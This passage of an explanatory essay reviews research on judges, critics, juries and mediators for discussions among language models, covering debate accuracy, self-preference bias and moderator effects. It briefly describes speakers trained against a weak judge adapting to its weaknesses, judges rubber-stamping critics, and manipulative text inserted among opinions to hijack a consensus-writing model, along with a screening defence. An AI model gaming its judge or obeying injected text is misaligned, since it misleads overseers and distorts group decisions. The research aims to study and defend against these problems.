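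Many practical questions combine facts and interests. One of Pitre and colleagues' examples is whether cities should ban building on the coast even if the ban reduces economic growth. Participants have good reason to follow whichever model forecasts best on how often a district is likely to flood, since that is a factual matter. But how much growth to give up for safety is a question of interests, and forecasting well doesn't entitle a model to a larger say in it. An organiser could settle the forecast first and then give every stakeholder the same figures to argue from.

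## A single neutral judge

Speaking orders and message caps leave the final decision with the participants, so a stubborn model or a mistaken majority can still determine the outcome. With a neutral judge, a person or another model with no side in the discussion reads what the participants wrote and chooses the answer. A participant then has to convince the judge, and refusing to change its answer or having an ally does not help by itself.

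The best-known version of this proposal comes from AI safety research. In 2018, Irving and colleagues suggested that two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers while a person or a weaker model decides which is right. They wanted a way to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, and they assumed that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. An organiser who uses a judge to keep a strong model from dominating relies on a similar assumption, because the judge helps only if the quality of the arguments sways it more than the skill of the speaker.

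### People who hear both sides

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether reading a debate corrects a judge's mistaken beliefs. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten developments in science and technology that most people know little about. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and so held back an existing market. The false one is that the government paid for exploratory research into such flights and then gave up on them as unviable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two statements over three rounds. They wrote simultaneously and were told to use at most 100 words per turn.

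Each human judge chose a statement, read one debate and chose again. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the general topic, for example that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Judges in a comparison group heard from only one copy of Claude, which argued for either the true or the false statement, and they could ask it questions. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the percentages that Carro and colleagues report.

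| What the judge heard | Judges | Right before (percent) | Right after (percent) | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides | 92 | 41.3 | 57.6 | 19 people | 4 people |
| One side only | 80 | 51.3 | 48.8 | 16 people | 18 people |

The 16-point gain after a debate is statistically significant, but the judges still did only moderately well. Random guessing would do at least as well as these 92 people about one time in eleven.

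The two groups also started from different levels, so it is fairer to separate the judges who began right from those who began wrong. Of the judges who began wrong, 35 percent switched to the true statement after a debate and 41 percent after hearing one side. Of those who began right, 11 percent gave up the true statement after a debate and 44 percent after hearing one side. Debate therefore corrected no more mistakes than a lone speaker did, but far fewer judges abandoned a correct answer after it. The groups are small, but the difference among judges who began right is large.

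Hearing one side also made people more confident without making them more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, compared with a rise from 58 to 68 after a debate. After a debate, confidence was a useful sign of accuracy. Carro and colleagues combined the judges who had read a debate with others who had read one before a group conversation, and found that 61 percent of all verdicts were right, compared with 75 percent of those given with a confidence of 85 or more. An organiser could accept only the confident verdicts, but they made up little more than a quarter of the total.

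### Model judges

Carro and colleagues then had language models judge the same debates. In one version, the models received no special instructions. In another, a prompt gave each judge a true or a false belief about the general topic, to imitate the mixed beliefs of the human judges. The table shows the percentage of correct choices before and after the debate.

| Judge | No assigned belief, before | No assigned belief, after | Assigned belief, before | Assigned belief, after |
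|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 | 52.3 | 50.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 | 90.4 | 51.5 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.8 | 53.8 | 60.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 | 50.3 | 60.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 | 52.5 | 53.8 |

Only three of these ten changes are statistically significant: the gain for GPT-5.2 without an assigned belief, and the gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro with one. Three small open models all became less accurate when they had no assigned belief. Gemma 3 4B had the largest loss, falling from 72.3 percent before it read both sides to 47.5 percent afterward, which is no better than chance.

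The models without assigned beliefs already knew most of the answers, so they had less to gain from debate than the human judges. Carro and colleagues suggest that a debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. This would explain why model judges benefited in Khan and colleagues' earlier experiments, where the judge had not read the story the debaters were arguing about.

Claude Sonnet 4 was the only model that also judged after hearing one side. Without an assigned belief, its accuracy fell from 84.4 to 76.6 percent, about as much as after a debate, so the opposing speaker gave it no visible protection. With assigned beliefs, the two arrangements had opposite effects:

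| Belief assigned to Claude Sonnet 4 | Both sides, before | Both sides, after | One side, before | One side, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 91.4 | 93.4 | 92 | 75 |
| False | 13.1 | 8.1 | 11 | 21 |

A single speaker moved some of the judges away from their initial belief. Two opposing speakers left them slightly more attached to it, perhaps because a debate always contains arguments for the view the judge already holds. The prompt may also be partly responsible. It instructed the judges to answer from the assigned perspective but revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons, and Carro and colleagues acknowledge that some results may reflect how a model weighed these two instructions.

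Both debaters were copies of the same model, so the true and the false statement had equally capable advocates. The experiment therefore tests how well a judge resists a skilful argument for a false claim, but not whether a judge will side with a weaker debater who is right against a stronger one. To test that, researchers would have to pair Opus 4.5 with a weaker model, give each the true statement half of the time, and count how often the judge sides with the weaker model when that model has the true statement.

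### When a critic helps a weak judge

A judge may do better with a critic that looks for mistakes than with two advocates. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes experiments in which one model proposed a solution to a problem in programming, logic or mathematics. A second copy of the model, the critic, decided for itself whether the solution was right and gave its reasons. The two could then reply to each other. A weaker judge from the same model family decided whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the judge also decided after hearing only the proposer.

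The critic made the judge significantly more accurate in five of eight combinations of models and tasks, by between 2.5 and 10.9 percentage points. In the other three, the difference was at most 1.5 points and could have been due to chance. Most of the gain came from the judge rejecting more wrong solutions, where the critic could point to a specific fault, such as a test case that made a program fail. The judge did not become more likely to reject correct solutions.

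Elasky and colleagues give two reasons why some judges did not improve. Some were already about as good as the critic at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Others were too weak to use the criticism, so they summarised the arguments instead of checking them, and made mistakes in simple arithmetic when they did check.

Even the better judges relied heavily on the critic. The table shows the judge's recall, roughly the share of solutions it classified correctly.

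| Critic's and proposer's model | Judge | Recall when the critic was right (percent) | Recall when the critic was wrong (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 120B | gpt-oss 20B | 90.3 | 56.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | Qwen 3.5 35B | 87.5 | 46.6 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | Qwen 3 4B | 77.5 | 52.2 |

When the critic was wrong, the judges did about as well as they would have by guessing. Some of this drop would have occurred without the critic, because critics tend to be wrong on questions that are also hard for the judge. But Elasky and colleagues conclude that the judges were probably "just rubber stamping" the critic's verdict, even though the prompt told them to check the solution themselves.

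A rough calculation shows what this means for the division of power. If the critic is right with probability $q$, the Qwen 3.5 35B judge is right with probability

$$0.875\,q+0.466\,(1-q).$$

For a critic that is right 70 percent of the time, this gives 75 percent, so the judge adds something. For a critic that is right 90 percent of the time, it gives 83 percent, and the organiser would do better to skip the judge and accept the critic's verdict. The two figures meet when the critic is right about 79 percent of the time. (The calculation assumes that the judge's recall stays the same as the critic improves, which is unlikely to be exactly true.)

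### More talk from one speaker

The same experiments bear on whether a participant can win over a judge by talking more. Elasky and colleagues measured the judges with a score called macro-F1, because plain accuracy flatters a judge that approves everything. For each kind of solution, right and wrong, they calculated

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

and averaged the two results. For right solutions, $P$ is the share of the judge's approvals that were deserved, and $R$ is the share of right solutions that it approved. If 60.8 percent of solutions are right, a judge that approves all of them has an accuracy of 60.8 percent but a macro-F1 of only 0.378, because it never identifies a wrong one.

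On mathematics problems, judges did worse when the proposer explained its solution at length than when they saw only the solution. Their scores fell from 0.750 to 0.682 in the gpt-oss pair and from 0.641 to 0.535 in the larger Qwen pair. Elasky and colleagues read the transcripts of their less capable models and found that a lone proposer's explanations led the judge to approve wrong solutions much more often. A model can therefore still gain influence by talking when a judge makes the decision, at least if no other model answers it.

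The critic's first message helped the judge, but later turns made little difference. On logic puzzles, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.906 as a judge when it read the full exchange and 0.896 when it read only the solution and the critic's first message.

One reader objected that this is not a debate in the usual sense, since a critic that is free to agree has no reason to defend a losing position. This limits what we can learn about dominance from the results, which don't show how well a judge handles a strong model that is always trying to win. The same reader suspected that macro-F1 favoured the debates. Elasky and colleagues replied with results on another measure, on which guessing scores zero, and the five improvements were still significant.

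The size of the benefit also depends on how well the judge does without a critic. The related preprint *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) varied the judge's size and prompt. Scores with a critic stayed within 0.014 of each other, while scores without one moved up and down. A simpler prompt reduced the critic's benefit to 0.073 for a judge with 35 billion parameters. The preprint concludes that the original benefit was larger partly because the judge had done unusually badly on its own.

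### A judge that prefers its own model

A judge with no assigned side may still favour one of the speakers. *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (Liang et al., 2023) raised this problem. In its experiment, GPT-4 judged debates between GPT-4 and the weaker GPT-3.5, 200 in each of two arrangements. When GPT-4 argued the negative side, the judge chose GPT-4's answer 136 times and GPT-3.5's 52 times. When the two models switched sides, it chose GPT-4's answer 120 times and GPT-3.5's 77 times. The rest were ties.

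Liang and colleagues concluded that the GPT-4 judge favored the GPT-4 debater because both were the same model. The result does not prove this, because GPT-4 was also the better debater, and a fair judge would have chosen it more often too. Working alone, GPT-4 solved 51 percent of the arithmetic puzzles in the same paper, and GPT-3.5 solved 26 percent. To separate the two explanations, they would have needed GPT-3.5 or a third model to judge the same debates. They recommend using one model for every role or choosing a judge that differs from all the debaters. Only the second is possible in a group of strong and weak models.

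More recent work has found that this bias varies widely from judge to judge. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UDA*, had ten models answer 500 prompts and judge each other's answers in pairs. They compared each model's rating of itself with the average rating it received from the other nine. GLM-4-Flash rated itself 90 percent higher than the others did, while GPT-4o rated itself 38 percent lower. An organiser therefore cannot assume that every judge favours its own model, or correct all judges by the same amount. These gaps are not necessarily bias, since a judge that disagrees with the other nine may be right.

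The usual measurements may exaggerate self-preference. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) recalculated the figures for several judges after correcting for measurement errors. On mathematics problems, Llama 3.3 70B's self-preference fell from 29.4 to 4.4 percent, which was no longer clearly different from zero. Qwen 2.5 7B's fell from 46.6 to 18.9 percent, so a substantial preference remained.

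### Hiding who wrote each answer

An obvious remedy is to remove the authors' names before the judge reads the messages. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports an experiment in which ten models judged sets of story requirements that they and other models had picked from a common list. Because the requirements were already written, the judges could not identify a model's selection by its writing style. When they did not know who had made a selection, they no longer preferred their own. They scored a selection higher when it was labeled as their own and lower when it was labeled as another model's, whether or not the label was true.

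In a discussion, however, the judge reads whole arguments, and their style can reveal the author. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, note that leading models can recognise their own answers without a label. Replacing a few words with synonyms made recognition harder and reduced the judges' preference for their own answers. But when they removed the differences in style more thoroughly, the preference returned. They suggest that a judge can also recognise its own work by its content. A model may simply find its own line of reasoning convincing, even when it is worded differently, and rewording the text would not prevent that.

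Showing the names can have opposite effects on different judges. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that large models favoured their own answers less when they saw the names, while small models favoured theirs more. In Tian and colleagues' voting groups, showing the names increased GPT-5's share of wins. Hiding the names is easy and removes their effect, but choosing a judge from a different model family than any of the speakers does more to reduce bias.

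### Judging compared with voting

A judge needs only slightly more resources than a vote, so an organiser could reasonably consider either. Kaesberg compared them using groups of Llama 3 models in two sizes. The participants discussed a question for three rounds and each wrote a final answer. They then voted in one version, while in the other, another copy of the same model, which had no persona and had not joined the discussion, read the final answers and wrote the group's answer. The table also gives the score of a single copy of the larger model reasoning step by step on its own.

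| Task | Vote, 8B | Judge, 8B | Vote, 70B | Judge, 70B | One model alone, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 53.3 | 53.7 | 75.5 | 72.2 | 75.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 32.0 | 33.5 | 56.5 | 58.0 | 60.8 |
| GPQA | 30.5 | 27.6 | 45.7 | 42.9 | 45.9 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (finding answers in a text) | 56.2 | 57.2 | 69.5 | 65.7 | 68.0 |
| StrategyQA (combining several facts) | 58.5 | 53.7 | 81.2 | 82.9 | 78.2 |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 55.2 | 59.3 | 59.3 | 64.2 | 66.8 |
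| Hard mathematics | 9.5 | 9.2 | 12.0 | 19.2 | 26.7 |
| Average | 42.2 | 42.0 | 57.1 | 57.9 | 60.3 |

With each size of model, the judge did better than the vote on four tasks and worse on three, but which tasks these were differed between the sizes. Many of the differences are no larger than the variation between repeated runs, and the averages are almost equal. The judge's clearest advantage is on hard mathematics with the larger model, possibly because it can work through the problem again and write a new answer, while voters can only choose among existing answers. Even so, the single model did better than the judge on every task except StrategyQA.

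The comparison shows that being outside the discussion does not by itself make a judge more accurate than a vote. Showing the judge and voters who had proposed each answer made no clear difference, perhaps because the judge and all the participants were copies of one model, so the judge had no rival model to be biased against. Access to the full discussion made no clear difference either.

Another of Kaesberg's experiments suggests how easily such a judge accepts what it is told. He showed single copies of the model a group's answer and asked whether they agreed. On StrategyQA, they rejected about 70 percent of the answers when they saw only the answer, and about 10 percent when they could also read the discussion. The groups were usually right, so following the discussion was often sensible. But when he showed the copies deliberately wrong answers to the two MMLU tests, with no discussion,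 they rejected only about 60 percent, so a judge of this kind would let many errors through even if nobody argued for them.

### A judge weaker or stronger than the speakers

An organiser who appoints a judge still has to decide how capable it should be. A judge weaker than the strongest speaker may be unable to tell a good argument from a merely persuasive one, as Gemma 3 4B's results suggest. The strong model then has to persuade only the judge rather than the other participants.

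The danger grows if the speakers can learn what the judge favors. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes experiments that use a judge's verdicts as the reward for training the speakers, who gradually adapt to its weaknesses. The researchers created a weak judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. Its verdicts were least reliable with only one speaker, more reliable when an opponent replied, and most reliable when the first speaker could answer the opponent. That third message did not help a standard judge. But with one message from each side, the weak judge was still much less reliable than the standard one, so extra turns made up for only part of its weakness.

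By contrast, Elasky and colleagues found that replies added almost nothing. Their speakers had not been trained against the judge, which may be why the critic's first message was enough.

A judge stronger than all the speakers is harder to mislead, but it has little to gain from their discussion. The discussion is unnecessary if the judge can already answer correctly, and if the judge is wrong, its mistake becomes the group's answer and no majority can overrule it. Even among the human judges, who knew little about their topics, 69 of 92 ended with the statement they had chosen before reading the debate. Claude Sonnet 4 ended on the side of its assigned belief more than 90 percent of the time. These judges had no side in the debate, but the position they started with usually decided the outcome.

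A judge of intermediate strength might avoid both problems. Carro and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Kenton and colleagues in which debate could reduce accuracy when the judge was either much weaker than the debaters or the same model. They see a similar pattern in their own results, with the small open models too weak to evaluate Opus 4.5's arguments and Claude Sonnet 4 perhaps too close to Opus 4.5 in strength to benefit from debate. They call this interpretation tentative. GPT-5.2 started from almost the same accuracy as Claude Sonnet 4 but improved, so the gap in strength between judge and debaters cannot be the whole explanation.

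An organiser can find out which problem a judge has by asking for its own answer before it reads the discussion, as Carro and colleagues did. On questions where the judge and the strongest speaker initially disagree, the judge has become the dominant model if it nearly always returns to its own answer, while the strongest speaker still dominates if the judge nearly always adopts that speaker's answer, right or wrong.

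The dilemma is least serious when a judge can check a claim that it could not have worked out itself. A weak model may not be able to find the flaw in a program, but it can follow a critic's test case and see that the program fails. No such test can settle how much economic growth a city should give up for safety from floods. In a dispute like that, a single judge's leanings could decide the matter for everyone, which is the main argument for letting more than one side judge.

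## Judges drawn from more than one side

If no judge is free of leanings, the opposing sides can share the job. On some arbitration panels, each party names one arbitrator, and those two agree on a third. With language models, a bipartisan judge could be a panel of different models that reach a verdict together. It could also be a set of mediators, one for each faction, that summarize their own members' views before anyone combines them. Or it could be a single judge required to give both sides credit, for example by stating what each side got right before it decides.

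The evidence here comes from the nearest designs, because none of the experiments described tested a design called a "bipartisan judge" or had representatives of two opposing sides settle a dispute between them. A panel with one judge from each side would tie whenever both judges backed their own side. The organiser would then need a third judge or a tie-breaking rule, which brings back the problem of finding someone neutral.

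### A neutral participant that leans one way

Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, had models play a Republican, a Democrat and an American with no stated party. The three debated abortion, climate change, gun violence and illegal immigration for ten rounds, and the researchers ran each debate ten times. They instructed the two partisans to win over the neutral participant. Another model, Mistral 7B, rated each message from 1 to 7 on how strongly it supported a given statement, for example that the United States should adopt strict gun control.

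The neutral participant's ratings were generally closer to the Democrat's, and the Republican's tended to drift towards theirs, but on abortion the neutral participant stayed in the middle. Whichever partisan opened the debate pulled the others towards its side at first, but this mostly faded by the closing statements. The neutral participant did not favour the partisan that ran on the same model as itself, unlike the GPT-4 judge in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*.

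A judge with these leanings would favor one side from the start. Agreeing with one party on gun control does not prove bias, though, since the average American may agree with it too. The Republican's drift is also a problem for bipartisan judging, because a side gains little from having a model on the panel if that model gradually adopts the other side's view.

Bandaru and colleagues also ran debates without the neutral participant, but only between two members of the same party. When two Republicans debated alone, one usually dropped its assigned views and contradicted the other, so their positions were moderate and inconsistent and did not become more extreme. When the neutral participant joined, both stayed closer to typical Republican positions, and their views on immigration hardened over the rounds. Two Democrats with a neutral participant became more extreme on guns and abortion, and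 on guns the neutral participant moved with them.

The neutral participant may have had this effect by giving the partisans someone to persuade. It never acted as a judge, and the researchers never ran a debate between a Republican and a Democrat without it, so the study does not show whether opposing sides do better on their own. Most of the debates used Llama 3.2, and the other models also date from 2024 or early 2025, so current models may lean differently.

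### A jury of different models

In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested a panel whose members came from different developers but had no sides to represent. The jurors looked for mistakes in long solutions to mathematics problems. Each juror first read the problem and the numbered steps of the solution alone, then listed the faulty steps, explained what was wrong with each, rated how serious the mistake was and quoted the evidence.

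The researchers combined these lists in two ways. In "consolidation", one model read the solution and all the lists, checked each finding, added any mistakes the jurors had missed and wrote the verdict. In "deliberation", the jurors argued while a moderator chose who spoke next and what they should address. The chosen juror reread the solution, then agreed, objected, conceded or raised a new mistake, citing a numbered step for every claim. Deliberation ended when everyone agreed, a full round brought no new arguments or the arguments began to repeat. A finding entered the verdict if a majority endorsed it or nobody contested it.

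The main test used 200 solutions in which people had marked the faulty steps. If $R$ is the share of faulty steps that the jury flagged and $S$ is the share of sound steps that it left alone, its score is

$$\frac{2RS}{R+S},$$

which is high only if both shares are high. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, left about 90 percent of the sound steps alone but flagged only 62.5 percent of the faulty ones, for a score of 73.7. The "frontier" jury in the table consisted of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2. "Pooled" means that the verdict included every step that any juror had flagged.

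| Jury | Best juror alone | Deliberation | Consolidation | Pooled | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 83.9 | 84.4 | 83.2 | 81.5 | 75.0 |
| Frontier without GPT-5.4 | 73.7 | 81.7 | 81.3 | 82.0 | 70.5 |
| Five large open models | 69.4 | 80.2 | 78.8 | 79.3 | 59.3 |
| Five smaller open models | 65.4 | 80.8 | 79.3 | 79.4 | 54.9 |

Majority voting did badly because the jurors rarely flagged exactly the same steps. Pooling did nearly as well as deliberation, so most of the gain came from having several independent readers. But opposing sides could not simply pool their findings, because the verdict would then contain contradictory claims.

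The frontier jury scored only half a point more than GPT-5.4 did alone, well within the margin of error of about 2.5 points. Without GPT-5.4, however, the other four models together scored 8 points more than the best of them did alone. When the researchers cut the full jury from five members to two, it still scored 84.7, which they attribute to GPT-5.4. If one side of a bipartisan panel had a much stronger judge, the panel might likewise do about as well as that judge alone, even if both sides had the same number of seats.

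Although the frontier jury's score was similar to GPT-5.4's, it flagged more of the faulty steps (87.1 percent, compared with 82.8 percent) and also raised more false alarms. The other jurors may therefore have changed some of the findings.

A jury made up of copies of one model can do well on this task. Three copies of gpt-oss 120B scored 82.3 after deliberation, while the best copy scored 69.3 alone. This jury made about eleven times as many model calls as Claude Opus 4.6 working alone, but cost \$12 for all 200 solutions instead of \$79. Copies can catch each other's oversights in mathematics because a juror can check a step once another juror points to it. In a political dispute, copies of one model would probably share the same leanings, and a second reading would not correct them.

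### How much the moderator matters

During deliberation, the moderator sees only what the jurors write. Wang and colleagues withheld the problem and its solution from it because a moderator that formed its own view could become "a covert extra juror" and suppress dissent by never calling on dissenters. They did not test whether this works. The moderator still reads detailed arguments about the solution, chooses the speakers and writes the final verdict.

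To test the moderator's effect, the researchers changed only the moderator and kept the jurors and their initial findings the same. The table shows the results with deliberation.

| Jury | Moderator | Moderator's own score as a juror | Jury's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large open models | MiniMax-M3 | 50.4 | 82.3 |
| | GLM-5.2 | 69.4 | 81.7 |
| | Kimi K2.6 | 53.8 | 81.4 |
| | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 66.5 | 80.2 |
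| | Nemotron 3 Super | 50.6 | 78.6 |
| Smaller open models | Gemma 4 31B | 51.3 | 82.0 |
| | gpt-oss 120B | 65.4 | 80.8 |
| | Qwen 3.6 27B | 56.3 | 80.5 |
| | MiniMax-M2.7 | 58.6 | 80.2 |
| | Nemotron 3 Super | 50.6 | 79.4 |

In deliberation, the best and worst moderators differed by 3.7 points for the large models and 2.6 for the smaller ones. With consolidation, the differences were 6.4 and 6.1 points. The larger gaps make sense because the consolidating model rules on every finding itself, so it is effectively a single judge with advisers. In deliberation, the jurors can defend their findings, and the verdict has to reflect what they endorsed.

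The differences with deliberation may be partly chance, since each score has a margin of error of about three points. Comparing the best of five moderators with the worst also exaggerates the typical effect. Still, MiniMax-M3, the weakest juror on its panel, scored highest as a moderator, so an organiser cannot assume that the model best at finding mistakes will also be the best moderator.

These figures measure the jury's accuracy but don't show which juror the moderator favoured. Every moderator in the table ran on the same model as one of the jurors, so a preference for its own model could have affected the verdict. On a bipartisan panel, a moderator from one side could do more damage during consolidation, where it can reject the other side's findings without a reply from that side.

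### Judges who reinforce a shared bias

A panel of judges can also make a bias worse. In *Judging with Many Minds* (2025), Ma, Zhang and colleagues tested a discussion based on ChatEval, a system in which several models discuss the quality of an answer, and found that it made judges less consistent. But *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025), a survey, reports that ChatEval's own ratings correlated with human ratings 10 to 16 percent better than a single model's did.

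In their experiment, a judge compared two answers to the same question and gave each a score. A critic, with encouragement to disagree, then replied, and the judge could revise its scores over three rounds. The researchers repeated the procedure after changing the prompt in a way that should not affect the verdict, such as reversing the order of the answers. They measured consistency as the share of verdicts that stayed the same:

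$$CR=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[y_i=y_i^{\text{modified}}\right],$$

where $y_i$ is the original verdict on pair $i$ and $y_i^{\text{modified}}$ is the verdict after the change.

Ma and colleagues also tested a "meta-judge". Several models judged the answers without reading each other's verdicts, and the meta-judge then either picked one of the verdicts or wrote its own. The table shows the change in consistency compared with a single judge, in percentage points, using the midpoints of the ranges they report.

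| Change to the prompt | After one round with a critic | With a meta-judge |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing the order of the answers | −9.4 | +0.1 |
| Lengthening one answer | −8.4 | −1.1 |
| Adding that most people prefer one answer | −4.4 | −2.6 |
| Asking the judge to reason first | −11.1 | −2.0 |

Two more rounds of debate barely changed the consistency scores. Larger models had the problem too. When DeepSeek-V3 debated a copy of itself, its consistency after the answers were reordered fell from 82 to 72 percent on one of the two question sets.

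Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias, but some of the drop in consistency could come from instability. A critic that has to disagree may cause the judge to change its verdict at random, which would lower consistency even in an unbiased judge. Running the same debate twice with an unchanged prompt would show how often this happens.

The meta-judge had a smaller problem, which depended on the number of judges. Its verdicts were significantly less consistent than a single judge's when there were two judges, but the overall difference was no longer significant with three or four. Two judges, one for each side, may therefore be the least reliable panel size, although the judges tested here did not represent sides.

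The researchers also added a judge modified so that the order of the answers could not affect its verdict. As a critic, it helped GPT-4o mini become slightly more consistent with every round. But when a meta-judge chose among several verdicts, it picked this judge's less often than chance would predict. This judge ran on an older model, Qwen 1.5, so its explanations may have been less convincing. The result suggests that a judge without the shared bias can help if the others have to respond to it, but may have little effect if a meta-judge can ignore its verdict.

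In the jury experiment, deliberation did slightly better than consolidation, which resembles a meta-judge that writes its own verdict. The two studies do not necessarily conflict, because Wang and colleagues measured accuracy on mistakes that jurors could check, while Ma and colleagues measured consistency in choosing the better of two answers. Wang and colleagues' jurors also wrote their findings independently before arguing, whereas Ma and colleagues' critic read the judge's verdict first and was told to oppose it.

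### One mediator, one per faction, or none

Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, tested whether factions are better off with their own mediators. Models stood in for members of the Swiss parliament from six parties, drawing on the members' speeches and votes from 2003 to 2023. In each discussion, participants from a single party tried to agree on a statement about one of twelve proposals that went to a national vote between 2024 and 2026.

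In the main arrangement, a central mediator read all the positions and drafted four statements of at most 200 tokens each. The participants commented on each draft, and a program turned their overall verdicts into ratings from 1 to 5. The draft with the highest average rating became the group's statement, and the mediator used the comments on it to write four new drafts. This continued for five rounds, and the participants never read each other's messages directly.

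Gudiño-Rosero grouped the members into factions according to how they had voted in parliament. A statement covers a faction if the faction's average rating is at least 3.75. With $K$ factions and an average rating of $\bar r_k$ from faction $k$, coverage is

$$C=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}\left[\bar r_k\geq 3.75\right].$$

Suppose a party has factions of five, four, two and two members. A statement that covers only the two largest factions represents nine of the 13 members, but its coverage is 50 percent because each faction counts equally.

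However, the rule for choosing a draft weights each member equally, so larger factions have more influence. Suppose one draft gets 4.5 from everyone in the two larger factions and 2.5 from everyone else, while another gets 3.8 from everyone. The group adopts the first because its average is higher, at 3.88, even though the second would cover all four factions. A mediator required to credit every side would need a selection rule that also gives each side equal weight.

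Gudiño-Rosero compared the central mediator with two alternatives:

| Arrangement | Who drafts the statement | Coverage compared with one central mediator |
|---|---|---|
| One mediator per faction | Each sums up its faction, and a central mediator combines the summaries | Higher for the Greens and Die Mitte, a centrist party; lower for the other parties tested |
| No mediator | Every participant writes a draft, and the highest-rated one wins | Lower for all three parties tested |

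Faction mediators had no general advantage. They may help a small faction by summarizing its views separately, but they also add a step where details can be lost. The central mediator still wrote the final drafts, so this did not test factions sharing the decision.

Discussions without a mediator scored worse, but the comparison may exaggerate the difference. The coverage score for a round averages all the drafts, including those the group did not adopt. If Gudiño-Rosero scored the mediator-free discussions the same way, a few one-sided drafts would have lowered the score even when the winning draft covered most factions. Discussions without a mediator were too expensive to test for the Social Democrats and the Swiss People's Party.

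### A judge bound to credit both sides

Of the designs tested, the central mediator is the closest to a single judge that has to credit every side. Its statements covered significantly more factions than the party's own press release in 47 of 62 comparisons. But the models that rated the statements had also commented on earlier drafts, so the mediator could adapt to them, while the parties wrote their press releases to persuade voters.

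The result also depends on how well the models represented the politicians. To check this, Gudiño-Rosero had models rate the same press releases using the politicians' later speeches on the proposals. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.68 for the Social Democrats but only 0.22 for the right-wing Swiss People's Party. A mediator can treat every representative equally and still serve one side better if the other side's representatives misstate its views.

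Writing a statement that covers several factions of one party is easier than settling a dispute between opponents, because the statement can mention everyone's concerns without deciding anything, while a judge has to reach a verdict that at least one side may dislike. Gudiño-Rosero also warns that combining those concerns into a single position can hide disagreements that voters need to see.

*When AIs Judge AIs* describes a design in which a critic acts as prosecutor, a defender argues for the answer under review, and a grader acts as judge. This ensures that the grader reads a case for each side, but doesn't require it to give either case any weight.

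A stronger duty to credit both sides could do harm when one side is wrong. In the moon-landing exercise, groups did worse when they compromised with members who knew less than their expert. The duty is easier to defend when participants represent stakeholders who should have an equal chance to influence the outcome. A judge could also acknowledge the best argument on each side without compromising between their conclusions.

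A judge that must take every side's text seriously may also be easier to manipulate. In another experiment, Gudiño-Rosero inserted manipulative text among people's opinions on British political questions and had models write a consensus statement. The models were especially vulnerable when opinion was almost evenly divided, which is when a dispute most needs a judge. Attacks that read like reasoned instructions also worked well. The attacks were much less successful against a defence that screened for them, put the opinions into a structured form and trained the model further.
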